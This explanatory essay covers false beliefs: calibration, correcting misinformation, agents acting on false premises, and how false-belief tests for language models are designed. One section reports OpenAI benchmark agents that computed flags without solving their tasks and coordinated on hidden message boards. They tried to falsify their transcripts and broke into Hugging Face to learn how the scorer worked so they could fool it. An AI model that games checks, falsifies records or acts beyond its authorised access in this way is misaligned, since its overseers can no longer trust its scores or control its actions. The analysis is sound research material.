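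### Scoring calibration

With a record of several predictions, the courier can check her *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 95 per cent likely happen 95 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. If the courier says on ten mornings that the bridge is 95 per cent likely to be open, and it is closed on five of them, her forecasts are badly calibrated.

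A common way to score forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Here an open bridge counts as 1 and a closed one as 0, and a perfect score is zero. The courier's forecast of 95 per cent scores 0.05², or 0.0025, on an open day and 0.95², or 0.9025, on a closed day. The bridge was open on about half the days, so her average is about 0.45. A forecast of 50 per cent every morning would have scored 0.25.

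She can also work out that, if her belief is right, her expected score is 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025, or just under 0.05. Her actual score is more than nine times that. If the bridge really were open on 95 per cent of days, she would see five or more closures in ten trips only about once in 16,000 sets of ten. So she can tell that something is wrong even if she has never considered any other figure for the bridge. In that case the poor score is her only sign, because Bayesian updating only moves probability between hypotheses she already has.

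A forecaster can be well calibrated without understanding what she is forecasting. If a bridge is open on half of all days, someone who always gives a 50 per cent chance that it will be open is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which days it will be. If the bridge closes at high tide, a colleague with a tide table could forecast with almost no error.

Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the courier gives each of two bridges a 70 per cent chance of being open, but one is open on 50 per cent of days and the other on 90. If she uses both equally often, her 70 per cent forecasts will come true about 70 per cent of the time.

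Small errors take a long time to detect. If the bridge were really open on 90 per cent of days, she would need about 145 days, on average, before the evidence favoured that figure over 95 per cent by 20 to 1. That error would do no harm, since the bridge would still be the faster route. Someone who makes a decision only once has no series of outcomes to check her belief against. Her record on other questions may show that she tends to be overconfident, but not whether she is overconfident about this one.

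### Comparing the belief with a named rival

A poor score is a sign that the courier is wrong, but to work out what to believe instead she needs a rival hypothesis, such as that the bridge is open on 50 per cent of days. As before, each closed day favours this rival by 10 to 1, and each open day favours her old belief by 1.9 to 1. Together, five closed days and five open days favour the rival by 10⁵ ÷ 1.9⁵, or about 4,000 to 1. So even if she began by favouring her old belief by 1,000 to 1, she should now favour the rival by about 4 to 1.

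The size of the swing depends on the rival she names:

| Proportion of days the bridge is open | How strongly the ten days favour it over 95% | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | – | 0.45 |
| 90% | 24 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 1,700 to 1 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 4,000 to 1 | 0.25 |

If she compared her old belief only with 90 per cent, 90 per cent would score much better and still be badly wrong. She should therefore also compare its score with the one she would expect if 90 per cent were right. That expected score is 0.09, so a score of 0.41 would show her that 90 per cent is wrong too.

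She should also choose the rival hypothesis before she looks at the results. Afterwards, she could invent the hypothesis that the bridge was bound to close on exactly those five days. That hypothesis fits the record perfectly, making the record 1,024 times as likely as even the 50 per cent hypothesis does. But its prior probability should be tiny, because she could have invented a similar hypothesis for any other pattern of closures.

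Comparison can't separate two hypotheses that predict the same observations. To do that, she has to collect observations of a different kind.

### Trying what the model advises against

None of these checks helps a courier who always takes the ring road because she thinks the bridge is open on only half of days, when it is open on 90 per cent. Because she never tries the bridge, her predictions always come true, and no other estimate of how often it is open would fit her record better.

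To find this error she has to take the bridge, although she expects to lose an average of 15 minutes each time. Ten attempts would save her about an hour and a half, though she expects them to lose her two and a half hours. If the bridge were open on nine of the ten days, the results would favour a 90 per cent chance of its being open over a 50 per cent chance by about 40 to 1. She would notice her error because taking the bridge kept turning out better than she expected.

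One attempt is seldom enough, because finding the bridge open on the first day would favour the higher figure by only 1.8 to 1. There is also a one in ten chance that her first attempt will fall on a day when the bridge is closed, which would favour her old belief by 5 to 1 and might well discourage her from trying again.

Exploration corrects mistakes about actions the agent has been avoiding. It doesn't help the instructor who thinks that praise harms performance, because she already tries both praise and criticism. Some trials are also too dangerous, such as drinking from the bottle to find out whether it holds petrol. But a less risky action often gives the same information. The man can smell the bottle, and the courier can look at the bridge on her day off.

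### Tracing where the sources got it

People get many of their beliefs from others, and agreement among several sources is good evidence only if they didn't all get the claim from the same place. Suppose a courier is 95 per cent sure that a bridge is open, and then three colleagues tell her that it is closed today. Each colleague would say this on 80 per cent of the days when the bridge is closed and on 20 per cent of the days when it is open, so one report favours "closed" by 4 to 1.

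| Where the colleagues got it | Strength of the three reports together | Chance that the bridge is open | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each went and looked | 64 to 1 | 23% | Ring road |
| All heard the same person say it | 4 to 1 | 83% | Bridge |

People don't seem to make this correction by themselves. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which participants read the same statement several times from the same person. The more often they read it, the more widely they thought other people shared the view. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* also found that repeating misleading information generally made it more influential, while spreading it across different sources had no additional effect. AI agents that repeat one another's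 claims can create the same false appearance of agreement.

Tracing a claim can be slow, because each source may have got it from somebody else. If several sources turn out to rely on one person, the claim may still be true, but it has less support than it seemed to have. Independent sources can also be wrong. Many of Coronel's participants separately remembered the immigration figures the wrong way round, because they shared an expectation.

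### Still reasoning from a belief after giving it up

Someone who learns that a belief is false may still keep using it. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect* and mostly study it with claims that someone else makes and then retracts.

In the best-known experiment, published by Johnson and Seifert in 1994, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One group read that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the first group referred to the paint and gas much more when explaining the fire, by about 1.5 standard deviations. According to Lewandowsky and colleagues, a retraction at most halves the number of references to the retracted information, even among people who remember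 the retraction, and in some studies it had no effect.

In *I know it's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions, such as where the explosions probably happened. Those who had read the false report gave an average of 21.7 of the 60 points to the answers based on it, compared with 15.8 in the control group and 15 for an even split. Both groups again remembered the story equally well. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations, less than half the original, but with so few participants the true effect could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3.

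An earlier study by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, compared different groups. The control group read only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. This group mentioned paint and gas as often as people who had first read the false report. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that a correction can spread the idea it denies. Laurent and colleagues point out that the correction may have worked, and that both groups may have mentioned flammable materials as anyone might when explaining a fire.

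*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) covers 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Corrections didn't entirely remove the effect of false information, but the average remaining effect was tiny, a correlation of 0.05 that was only just statistically significant. The effect may depend on what the false information is about. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which participants read, for example, that a man had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and then read a retraction. The evidence was mixed on whether the retracted claim still affected their impression of him.

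Researchers recently disagreed about how to measure whether corrections work. In 2023 Chan and Albarracín reported that attempts to correct false beliefs about science were, on average, unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations that was not clearly different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure combines how much a correction reduces a false belief with how much of the belief remains, counted as a negative. The blog Data Colada compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost, counted as a negative, gives zero, even though the diet worked.

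In a published reply, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the pooled figure as a measure of whether correction outweighs what persists, and say they never claimed that corrections have no effect. They estimate the effect of correction alone at 0.39. Butler and colleagues seem right that this is the figure to use when asking whether corrections help, but it may be somewhat too high, because Chan and Albarracin also found signs that studies of ineffective corrections tend to go unpublished.

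One explanation for the continued influence is that the retraction leaves readers without a cause for the fire, so they fall back on the paint and gas. This fits the finding that corrections work better when they supply an alternative, such as arson. By the same reasoning, the courier will probably give up her old figure more easily if she learns that the bridge closes at high tide than if she learns only that she was wrong.

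Lewandowsky and colleagues say it also helps to give people a specific warning before they meet the false claim, and to repeat the retraction if they have met the claim several times. However, *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), a review of 65 studies, found that rebuttals after a false claim (correlation of 0.38) worked better than warnings before it (0.16). Corrections also had much less effect on real-world false beliefs (0.14) than on ones created for an experiment (0.48).

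Lewandowsky and colleagues also warned that repeating a false claim to correct it could make it more familiar and so more believable. Later evidence mostly contradicts this warning. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a retraction worked better when it explicitly reminded readers of the original claim, perhaps because they could then see what had to change.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether false information is harder to correct when a news story only implies it. According to Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*, the psychologists Patrick Rich and Maria Zaragoza found that it is, but later experiments found no difference. If implied information is harder to correct, people checking their own beliefs could have more trouble fixing errors, since they inferred many of those beliefs from what they saw or read.

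The effect of a correction also fades with time. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports an experiment that tested people either immediately or after a delay. In the immediate test, a correction explained 49 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in how far people relied on a false claim. After a delay, it explained only 7 per cent. The share explained by the false claim itself fell less, from 43 to 15 per cent. It would therefore help a courier who has worked out that the bridge is open on half of days to write the new figure where she plans her route.

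## AI agents that acted on false premises

An AI agent that works on one task for hours or days bases later decisions on its earlier conclusions, so a single false belief can misdirect a lot of work. "Belief" here means a claim that an agent stores or states and then uses to choose what to do, whether or not it is convinced of it the way a person would be.

### Its own mistake or somebody else's falsehood

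*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) reports experiments in a simulated mining settlement where five agents draw water, dig ore and haul it. The agents are simple deterministic programs with stores of beliefs, not language models. A ledger outside their control checks every attempted action against the settlement's real state and either accepts it or refuses it with a reason.

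In one experiment, agents misinformed themselves by forming speculative hypotheses from their existing beliefs while "asleep". They formed between 17 and 19 hypotheses in each of three runs but acted on only one per run, that a load of ore was lying loose. Someone had already delivered the load, so the ledger rejected the agents' attempts to haul it. The attempts continued all week, with an average of 828 rejected per run. In matching runs without sleep, the agents formed no such hypotheses.

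In a separate experiment, an outside source told all five agents about a load of ore that had never existed. The researchers had written this claim and knew it was false, so it is a case of deception, and a useful comparison. They also set how far the agents trusted the source:

| Attitude to the source | What became of the claim | Futile attempts per run |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | All five agents accepted it | 837 to 961 |
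| No check at all | All five agents accepted it | 884 to 992 |
| Distrust | The agents rejected it every time | None |

The outside falsehood therefore did about as much harm as the self-generated one. This probably reflects how the agents work more than the nature of the two kinds of error. When they choose an action, they ignore where a belief came from and how strongly they hold it, and they never learn from a refusal, so any false belief that leads them to an action will keep them repeating it until the week ends. Each figure also comes from only three runs.

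The agents accepted or rejected the claim based on trust, without testing whether it was true. The distrustful agents avoided the falsehood, but they would have rejected a true report as well. The experiment couldn't measure how much that would harm them, because in the runs without the scripted claim, the source was a real language model that gave them no information in 266 consultations.

The ledger refused all 5,455 attempts based on the false claim, so nothing false entered the settlement's history. The agents kept their belief, although every refusal was evidence against it. A language model might have used that evidence. Marsden and colleagues replaced the agents' decision-making with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After one to three refusals, the model gave up on a load that someone else had reserved, whereas the original agents tried about 41 times. The researchers caution that the model may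 have acted at a different pace, and they never gave it the false claim about the ore.

In another experiment, a tribunal used beliefs to fill a gap in the evidence. It had to explain collapses in a mine, and in the 102 cases that counted, saboteurs had cut the supports at night, unseen. When examiners could read no tool marks, the tribunal never identified the culprit correctly. Without access to the inhabitants' beliefs, it left all 102 cases unexplained, which was the right answer given its evidence. When it could consult those beliefs, it blamed an innocent party in 60 cases and left 42 unexplained. The beliefs became useful once the researchers added a witness who had seen the sabotage. The tribunal then correctly named 16 saboteurs and never named the wrong one on a witness's word.

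### False facts among cooperative agents

An agent that has accepted a falsehood can pass it on in good faith, as Sam did with the weather forecast. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three language-model agents that debate a question and then settle on an answer. No agent had instructions to deceive. The researchers had a language model write passages containing false facts that pointed to a wrong answer, then put them into some agents' prompts as extra information, without warning that it might be false. The passages deceived the agents that received them, but any false facts those agents then passed on to the others were honest errors.

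A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. In most cases, irrelevant or empty passages changed accuracy by 6 points or less.

Becker and colleagues tested whether debate protects against misinformed agents by comparing it with a majority vote among three copies of the model that answered separately, with the same number misinformed. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded others who would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, a vote tends to give the wrong answer, and debate did better by up to 24 points for two of the three models, though much less consistently for the third. These figures are for passages chosen because they reliably pointed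 to the wrong answer, so ordinary mistakes may do less harm.

The false answer spread because misinformed agents disagreed with the others much more often, which gave it more chances to be adopted. In any one disagreement, an uninformed agent was no more likely to adopt a misinformed agent's answer than any other colleague's.

When the agents voted, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points, and it didn't significantly lower performance when the information was true. The warning is therefore a better defence than the settlement's blanket distrust, at least for models that can weigh a claim against their existing knowledge.

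In a test cited by Becker and colleagues, Trivedi (2026) gave language models a forensic examiner's interpretation of some file timestamps. It relied on an unsupported assumption about a default setting in Windows 10. The models knew enough to object, but most confirmed the interpretation.

### The check that OpenAI's agents expected

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a *flag*. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of those later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the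 agents' written reasoning (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Within hours of starting their main message board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without solving it. According to Wijk and colleagues, submitting that flag would have earned a perfect score. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, but the agents believed it would read theirs, see that they hadn't used the specified flaw, and disqualify them.

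The belief came partly from the task instructions, which told each agent to use only the specified flaw and said that any other approach would fail. The agents had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would look for cheating in their transcripts. Even if they were right about how the benchmark's creators score it, OpenAI could have scored it differently. Still, the inference was reasonable, and most people given the same instructions would probably have expected some kind of check. The instructions were deceptive only if their author knew that nothing enforced the rule. If the author assumed that a check existed, the false statement was an honest mistake.

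The belief changed the agents' behavior in at least three ways, one of which was that they put a lot of work into falsifying their transcripts. At least a fifth of the agents studied expressed interest in doing so, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small tests.

Second, agents gave up on their own tasks. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, because they assumed that the scorer would notice and disqualify it no matter what it did next. Other agents recruited poisoned agents for experiments likely to end the recruits' runs. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had no score left to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. Another agent, which had a very large budget left, decided that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed to end its run. Under the real scoring rule, both this agent and the reluctant one could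 have passed by submitting the flag they had already seen, so if they wanted a passing score, they gave it up because of a false belief.

Third, they looked for information about the scorer outside OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

### Agreement without new evidence

The agents had much better evidence for their claim about how to calculate flags than for their claim about the transcript check, though both spread on the same message board. An agent that had obtained its real flag compared it with the calculated one and reported that they matched. This comparison was new evidence, and it could have shown the claim to be wrong. For the transcript check, the agents had only the paper, the instructions and what they told one another. Even so, about ten hours after the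 board began, its founder told a newly arrived agent, as settled fact, that the scorer was "strict causal", the agents' term for a scorer that checks how an agent got its flag. The newcomer then organised hundreds of other agents to get round it.

Simon (2026), a Microsoft security researcher who previously studied how rumours spread in disasters, interprets this in *The Crowd in the Machine* as agreement growing while the evidence stayed the same. He applies Alvin Goldman's causal theory of knowledge, which counts a belief as knowledge only if the fact that makes it true helped to cause it. No transcript check existed, so none could have caused the belief, and repeating it could not supply the missing causal link. This is a large-scale example of the problem of sources that aren't independent. After cases of mistaken identity on the board, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically,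 but Simon points out that a signature shows who made a claim and adds no evidence for it. Signing also came too late to matter here, because most of the agents in the attack had already stopped running when it began on 13 July.

Simon's comparison of the agents to a cult seems too strong, because they did correct other mistakes. Their working environments sometimes reset without warning, and at first they blamed memory shortages. They dropped this idea when many agents reported resets without any shortage. One agent announced that the resets were periodic and predicted the next wave. When the prediction failed, other agents quickly said so.

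The agents never had a test like that for their belief about the scorer. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so an agent that passed with a calculated flag could not tell the others. Some agents left scripts behind to report on the scorer, but these showed only the beginning of the command that started it, not whether it read transcripts. A test required one agent to volunteer to submit a calculated flag and a script that could report whether it passed. The agents hoped to learn the result this way, but Wijk and colleagues could not determine how the last known attempt turned out. The belief also discouraged the test because an agent that expected disqualification had a reason not to submit, much as the courier's low estimate of the bridge kept her on the ring road.

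Some agents may have been less certain than the messages suggest. One that was close to submitting seems to have expected the flag to pass a simple check, but thought a strict judge might still fail it.

### Mistakes by the people who set the tasks

In some cases the false premise was part of the task. According to OpenAI, on 8 May an agent in training was unintentionally given an impossible task. It had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried, unsuccessfully, to get online. Four days later, another agent needed a file it couldn't reach, guessed that a different agent might have it, and left a note asking for it. Notes like this grew into the first message board.

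ExploitGym had the same problem, and its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. The agents often realised that their instructions were wrong. The agent that founded the July message board, for example, examined its program and concluded that the flaw could not reveal the flag. Agents that correctly thought their task impossible but wrongly expected a transcript check had a reason to attack the scoring process. If they had known the real scoring rule, they could have submitted a calculated flag, and if they had wrongly thought the task solvable, they might have kept working on it.

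OpenAI's staff also acted on a false premise, because they believed the agents were isolated when they ran the tests. On 27 June, responders had linked unusual activity to an improvised message board. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or its significance when testing resumed on 7 July. An organisation's decision-makers can therefore hold a false belief even when their colleagues have evidence against it.

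| Who acted on the false premise | What it was | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in the settlement | Delivered ore is still lying loose | Its own speculation |
| All five agents in the settlement | A non-existent load of ore is there to haul | Scripted false testimony |
| Agents debating with a misinformed colleague | The wrong answer is right | Another agent, in good faith |
| ExploitGym agents | The scorer will read transcripts | Their inference from a paper and the instructions, then one another |
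| The agent with the spreadsheet | The task can be done with the tools provided | An honest mistake by the people who set it |

The last row is the least certain case of false belief, because the agent may have suspected that the task was impossible and tried anyway.

### Whether the agents knew better

The false belief about scoring may matter less than this account implies if the agents knew they shouldn't break into Hugging Face and did so anyway. Early reports suggested otherwise. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. If so, they also had a false belief about what they were allowed to do.

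In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that took the attack to be part of its task, and strong evidence that agents often recognised it as unintended. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

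The agents were wrong about how OpenAI would score them and mostly right about what it had authorised. Their mistake about scoring helps to explain why they wanted information about the scorer, but not why they were willing to break into another company to get it. If they had known the real scoring rule, many would probably have submitted calculated flags and stopped. That might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face without making the agents any more trustworthy. They would still have been cheating, and OpenAI would have received inflated scores with much less evidence that anything was wrong.

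Their stated motives mostly fit this reading. An AI system classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Useful infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
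| Helping other agents | 21 |

If agents that could already calculate their flags had known that a flag was enough, they would have had little use for solutions either. But some of these motives didn't depend on a false belief. The agent that organised much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its tasks, though it said this was unlikely. It seems to have lost interest when the other agents found no connection.

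Training may explain their willingness better than either belief. OpenAI says the internal model mainly responsible had been trained during a period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may therefore have joined the others largely out of habit. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

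The transcripts are good evidence of what the agents wrote and did, and in what order, but weaker evidence of why, since an agent's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced it. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, including for the table of motives, which they did not check in detail. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

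An experiment could distinguish between the explanations better than more reading could. Researchers could give the same model the same impossible tasks in a secure environment and tell half of the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If agents search for information about the scorer because of the false belief, that search should largely disappear among those told the rule. If they search out of habit, they should keep searching even though they have nothing to gain. The investigators could not try this because they had no access to the internal model.

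## Designing a false-belief test for a language model

Testers usually check whether a language model can work out another person's false belief by giving it a story like Sally's and asking where the character will look. A right answer proves little by itself, because the story may have appeared many times in the model's training data, or the model may have learned that characters in such stories are always mistaken. A good test has to show that the answer depends on what the character knows. The tester can do this by changing only what she knows and checking whether the answer changes to match.

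### Where the test comes from

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched films of a person with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and usually chose the photograph that showed the solution. Daniel Dennett and several other philosophers replied that she could do this without thinking about beliefs. When people's beliefs are true, an animal can predict their behaviour from the facts alone, so the test needs someone whose belief is false. In Dennett's example, small children at a Punch and Judy show squeal with delight as Punch prepares to throw a box off a cliff, because they saw Judy climb out of it and know that he thinks she is still inside.

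Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into an experiment in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. Children had to point to where Maxi would look for it. None of the three- to four-year-olds got two stories of this kind right, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

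Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced the Sally-Anne test in 1985. About 85 per cent of typically developing preschoolers and of children with Down's syndrome said that Sally would look in the basket, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did. The experimenters also asked where the marble really was and where it had been at the start. Every child answered both questions correctly, so the autistic children's wrong answers did not come from losing track of the story.

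### One story in three versions

For a language model, a tester needs more controls than these. Suppose Priya and Tom share a workshop with a drawer and a tin in it, and the tester writes three versions of what happens:

1. *Absent.* Priya puts the key in the drawer and goes out to the yard. While she is out, Tom moves it to the tin. She comes back.
2. *Watching.* Priya puts the key in the drawer. Tom moves it to the tin, and each sees that the other is there. She goes out to the yard and comes back.
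3. *Peeking.* Priya puts the key in the drawer and goes out to the yard. Through the window she sees Tom move it to the tin, but he doesn't notice her. She comes back.

The watching version is a true-belief control. Priya still leaves and returns, so the model can't use her leaving as a sign that she is wrong. The same five questions follow each version:

| Question | Absent | Watching | Peeking |
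|---|---|---|---|
| Reality: where is the key? | Tin | Tin | Tin |
| Memory: where did Priya put it? | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Belief: where does Priya think it is? | Drawer | Tin | Tin |
| Action: Priya wants to keep the key from her brother. Where does she send him to look? | Tin | Drawer | Drawer |
| Second-order belief: where does Tom think Priya thinks it is? | Drawer | Tin | Drawer |

Tests usually ask where the character will look, but the answer is nearly always the same as the answer to the belief question. The question about the brother requires the model to combine Priya's belief with what she wants. Wimmer and Perner similarly asked what Maxi would tell a brother he wanted to mislead. The second-order question needs the peeking version because Tom is right about Priya's belief in the other two, so a model could answer correctly without considering what Tom thinks.

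Each of the following shortcuts gets many of the 15 answers right:

| Shortcut | Right answers out of 15 | A place where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Miss the move, and think the key is still in the drawer | 7 | Reality question |
| Assume that Priya is always wrong | 10 | Belief question, watching version |
| Assume that everyone knows where the key is | 11 | Belief question, absent version |
| Name the place Priya has in mind, even when asked about her brother | 12 | Action question |
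| Go by whether Priya was in the workshop during the move | 13 | Belief question, peeking version |
| Give Priya's belief when asked what Tom thinks she believes | 14 | Second-order question, peeking version |

The memory question helps interpret a wrong answer about Priya's belief. If the model also gives the wrong starting place for the key, it may have failed to follow the story, and its error about Priya is then weak evidence of how it handles beliefs.

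A model that ignores beliefs and assumes everyone knows the facts gets 73 per cent of the answers right. One that assumes Priya is always wrong gets every answer right in the absent version, which is the only version in many tests. An average score would make both models look fairly competent, but neither would get any credit if the test required all 15 answers to be right.

Under such strict scoring, a model that answers each question correctly 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would complete only 74 per cent of the sets. The tester should therefore report the share of complete sets alongside the accuracy on each kind of question. The tester should also repeat everything with the drawer and the tin exchanged. A model that always answers "drawer" then gets exactly half of the 30 answers right.

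*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) adopts two criteria from psychology that explain why the versions must be used together. First, the respondent's own view must differ from the character's, or a correct answer could reflect either view. The watching version fails this criterion on its own, since the key is in the tin and Priya knows it, so it is informative only when the same model has also answered "drawer" in the absent version. Second, no simpler process, such as matching words, should be enough to produce the answer.

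### Choices in six benchmarks

According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), most work on theory of mind in machines has focused on false-belief tests, usually Sally-Anne stories and the Smarties tube test. Six well-known benchmarks differ in who writes the stories and what the characters miss.

ToMi (2019) generates stories by filling templates with names, rooms and objects, so it can produce any number of them, with the correct answers already known. It also varies the order of events and adds irrelevant ones, to make fixed patterns less useful. The templates produce stilted sentences, such as "The boots is in the bathtub". The questions cover memory, reality, and first- and second-order beliefs, but many are about characters whose beliefs are true. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on a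 sample of ToMi. It answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly overall but only 46 per cent of the false-belief questions, which is no better than guessing.

Hi-ToM (2023) has similar stories with deeper nesting, up to what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks. In some stories the characters also talk to each other, and sometimes they lie. Adults also struggle with deep nesting, so a low score at the deepest level is hard to interpret without human scores for comparison.

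BigToM (2023) starts from a causal template in which what a person sees affects what she believes, and her belief and desire together affect what she does. A language model turns the template into stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Changing one sentence determines whether Noor sees the swap, so each false-belief story has a closely matched true-belief control. Some questions require inferring what Noor believed from what she does. Inverse planning is a way of modeling this inference.

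FANToM replaces stories with conversations that people join and leave. Kim and colleagues point out that a storyteller often gives the answer away with a line like "Carlos did not see this, so he does not know". In one conversation, Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever while Kailey is away getting a coffee. Six types of question then cover this piece of information, from "What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?" to a request to list everyone who knows it. Kailey doesn't know the breed but has no false belief about it, so a model could succeed here by tracking who heard what, without representing a false belief.

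OpenToM (2024) gives its characters personalities, preferences and reasons for moving things. Its questions cover where a character thinks an object is and how she would feel about the move. ToMBench (2024) is the broadest, with eight types of task, including faux pas and stories about sarcasm and white lies. Its questions are in both Chinese and English. Breadth makes it harder for a model to do well with one trick, but it also makes the overall score a weak measure of how the model handles false beliefs in particular.

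The early scores in this table belong to models that newer ones have replaced, so they are mainly of historical interest:

| Benchmark | Size | Scoring | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Over 1,000 test questions | Each question | GPT-3.5 at chance on false beliefs |
| Hi-ToM | Questions at five levels, from reality to fourth-order belief | Each question, and a stricter score that also requires all the lower levels | Accuracy fell as nesting got deeper |
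| BigToM | 5,000 questions | True-belief and false-belief versions both right | GPT-4 resembled people but was less reliable |
| FANToM | 256 conversations, about 10,000 questions | Each question, and all six types together | Every model far below people |
| OpenToM | 696 stories with 23 questions each | A measure that doesn't reward always giving the commonest answer | Better on locations than on feelings |
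| ToMBench | 2,860 questions | Multiple choice | GPT-4 about 10 points below people |

The FANToM results are good evidence for scoring each set of questions as a whole. After further training on part of the benchmark, one model beat people on some types of question, but it did much worse than people when it had to answer every type correctly about the same piece of information. If it had learned to track who knew what, changing the form of the question should not have mattered so much.

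### Kosinski's forty tasks and Ullman's alterations

In March 2023, Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that language models could solve most of 40 false-belief tasks. Half were Sally-Anne-style stories. The others involved mislabelled containers, such as a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see into it, reads the label, and the model has to complete a sentence about what she believes. The best version of GPT-3.5 solved about 90 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 95 per cent. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language.

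All the stories in that first version involved false beliefs, so a model that assumed the character was wrong would have done very well. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took the popcorn story and a story in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box. He changed each in four ways that should have changed the answer:

| Story | Alteration | Probability that GPT-3.5 gave the old answer |
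|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam can't read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes him | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat is *on* the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% |
| Cat | Mark has told John that he is going to move the cat | 97% |
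| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved it | 99% |

These figures are for sentences about what the character thinks. The failures were sometimes less clear with other sentences. For the transparent bag, popcorn was the model's more likely completion of "She loves eating", at 58 per cent.

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small ones and never learned to multiply.

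Kosinski responded by improving the test. In the revised study, Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave each false-belief story three true-belief controls. In the popcorn task, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in the bag. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, with the popcorn and the chocolate exchanged, and each version has one sentence about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model therefore had to complete 16 sentences correctly to get credit for one task. The effect on the older model was dramatic:

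| | Original tasks | Revised tasks with controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 75% |

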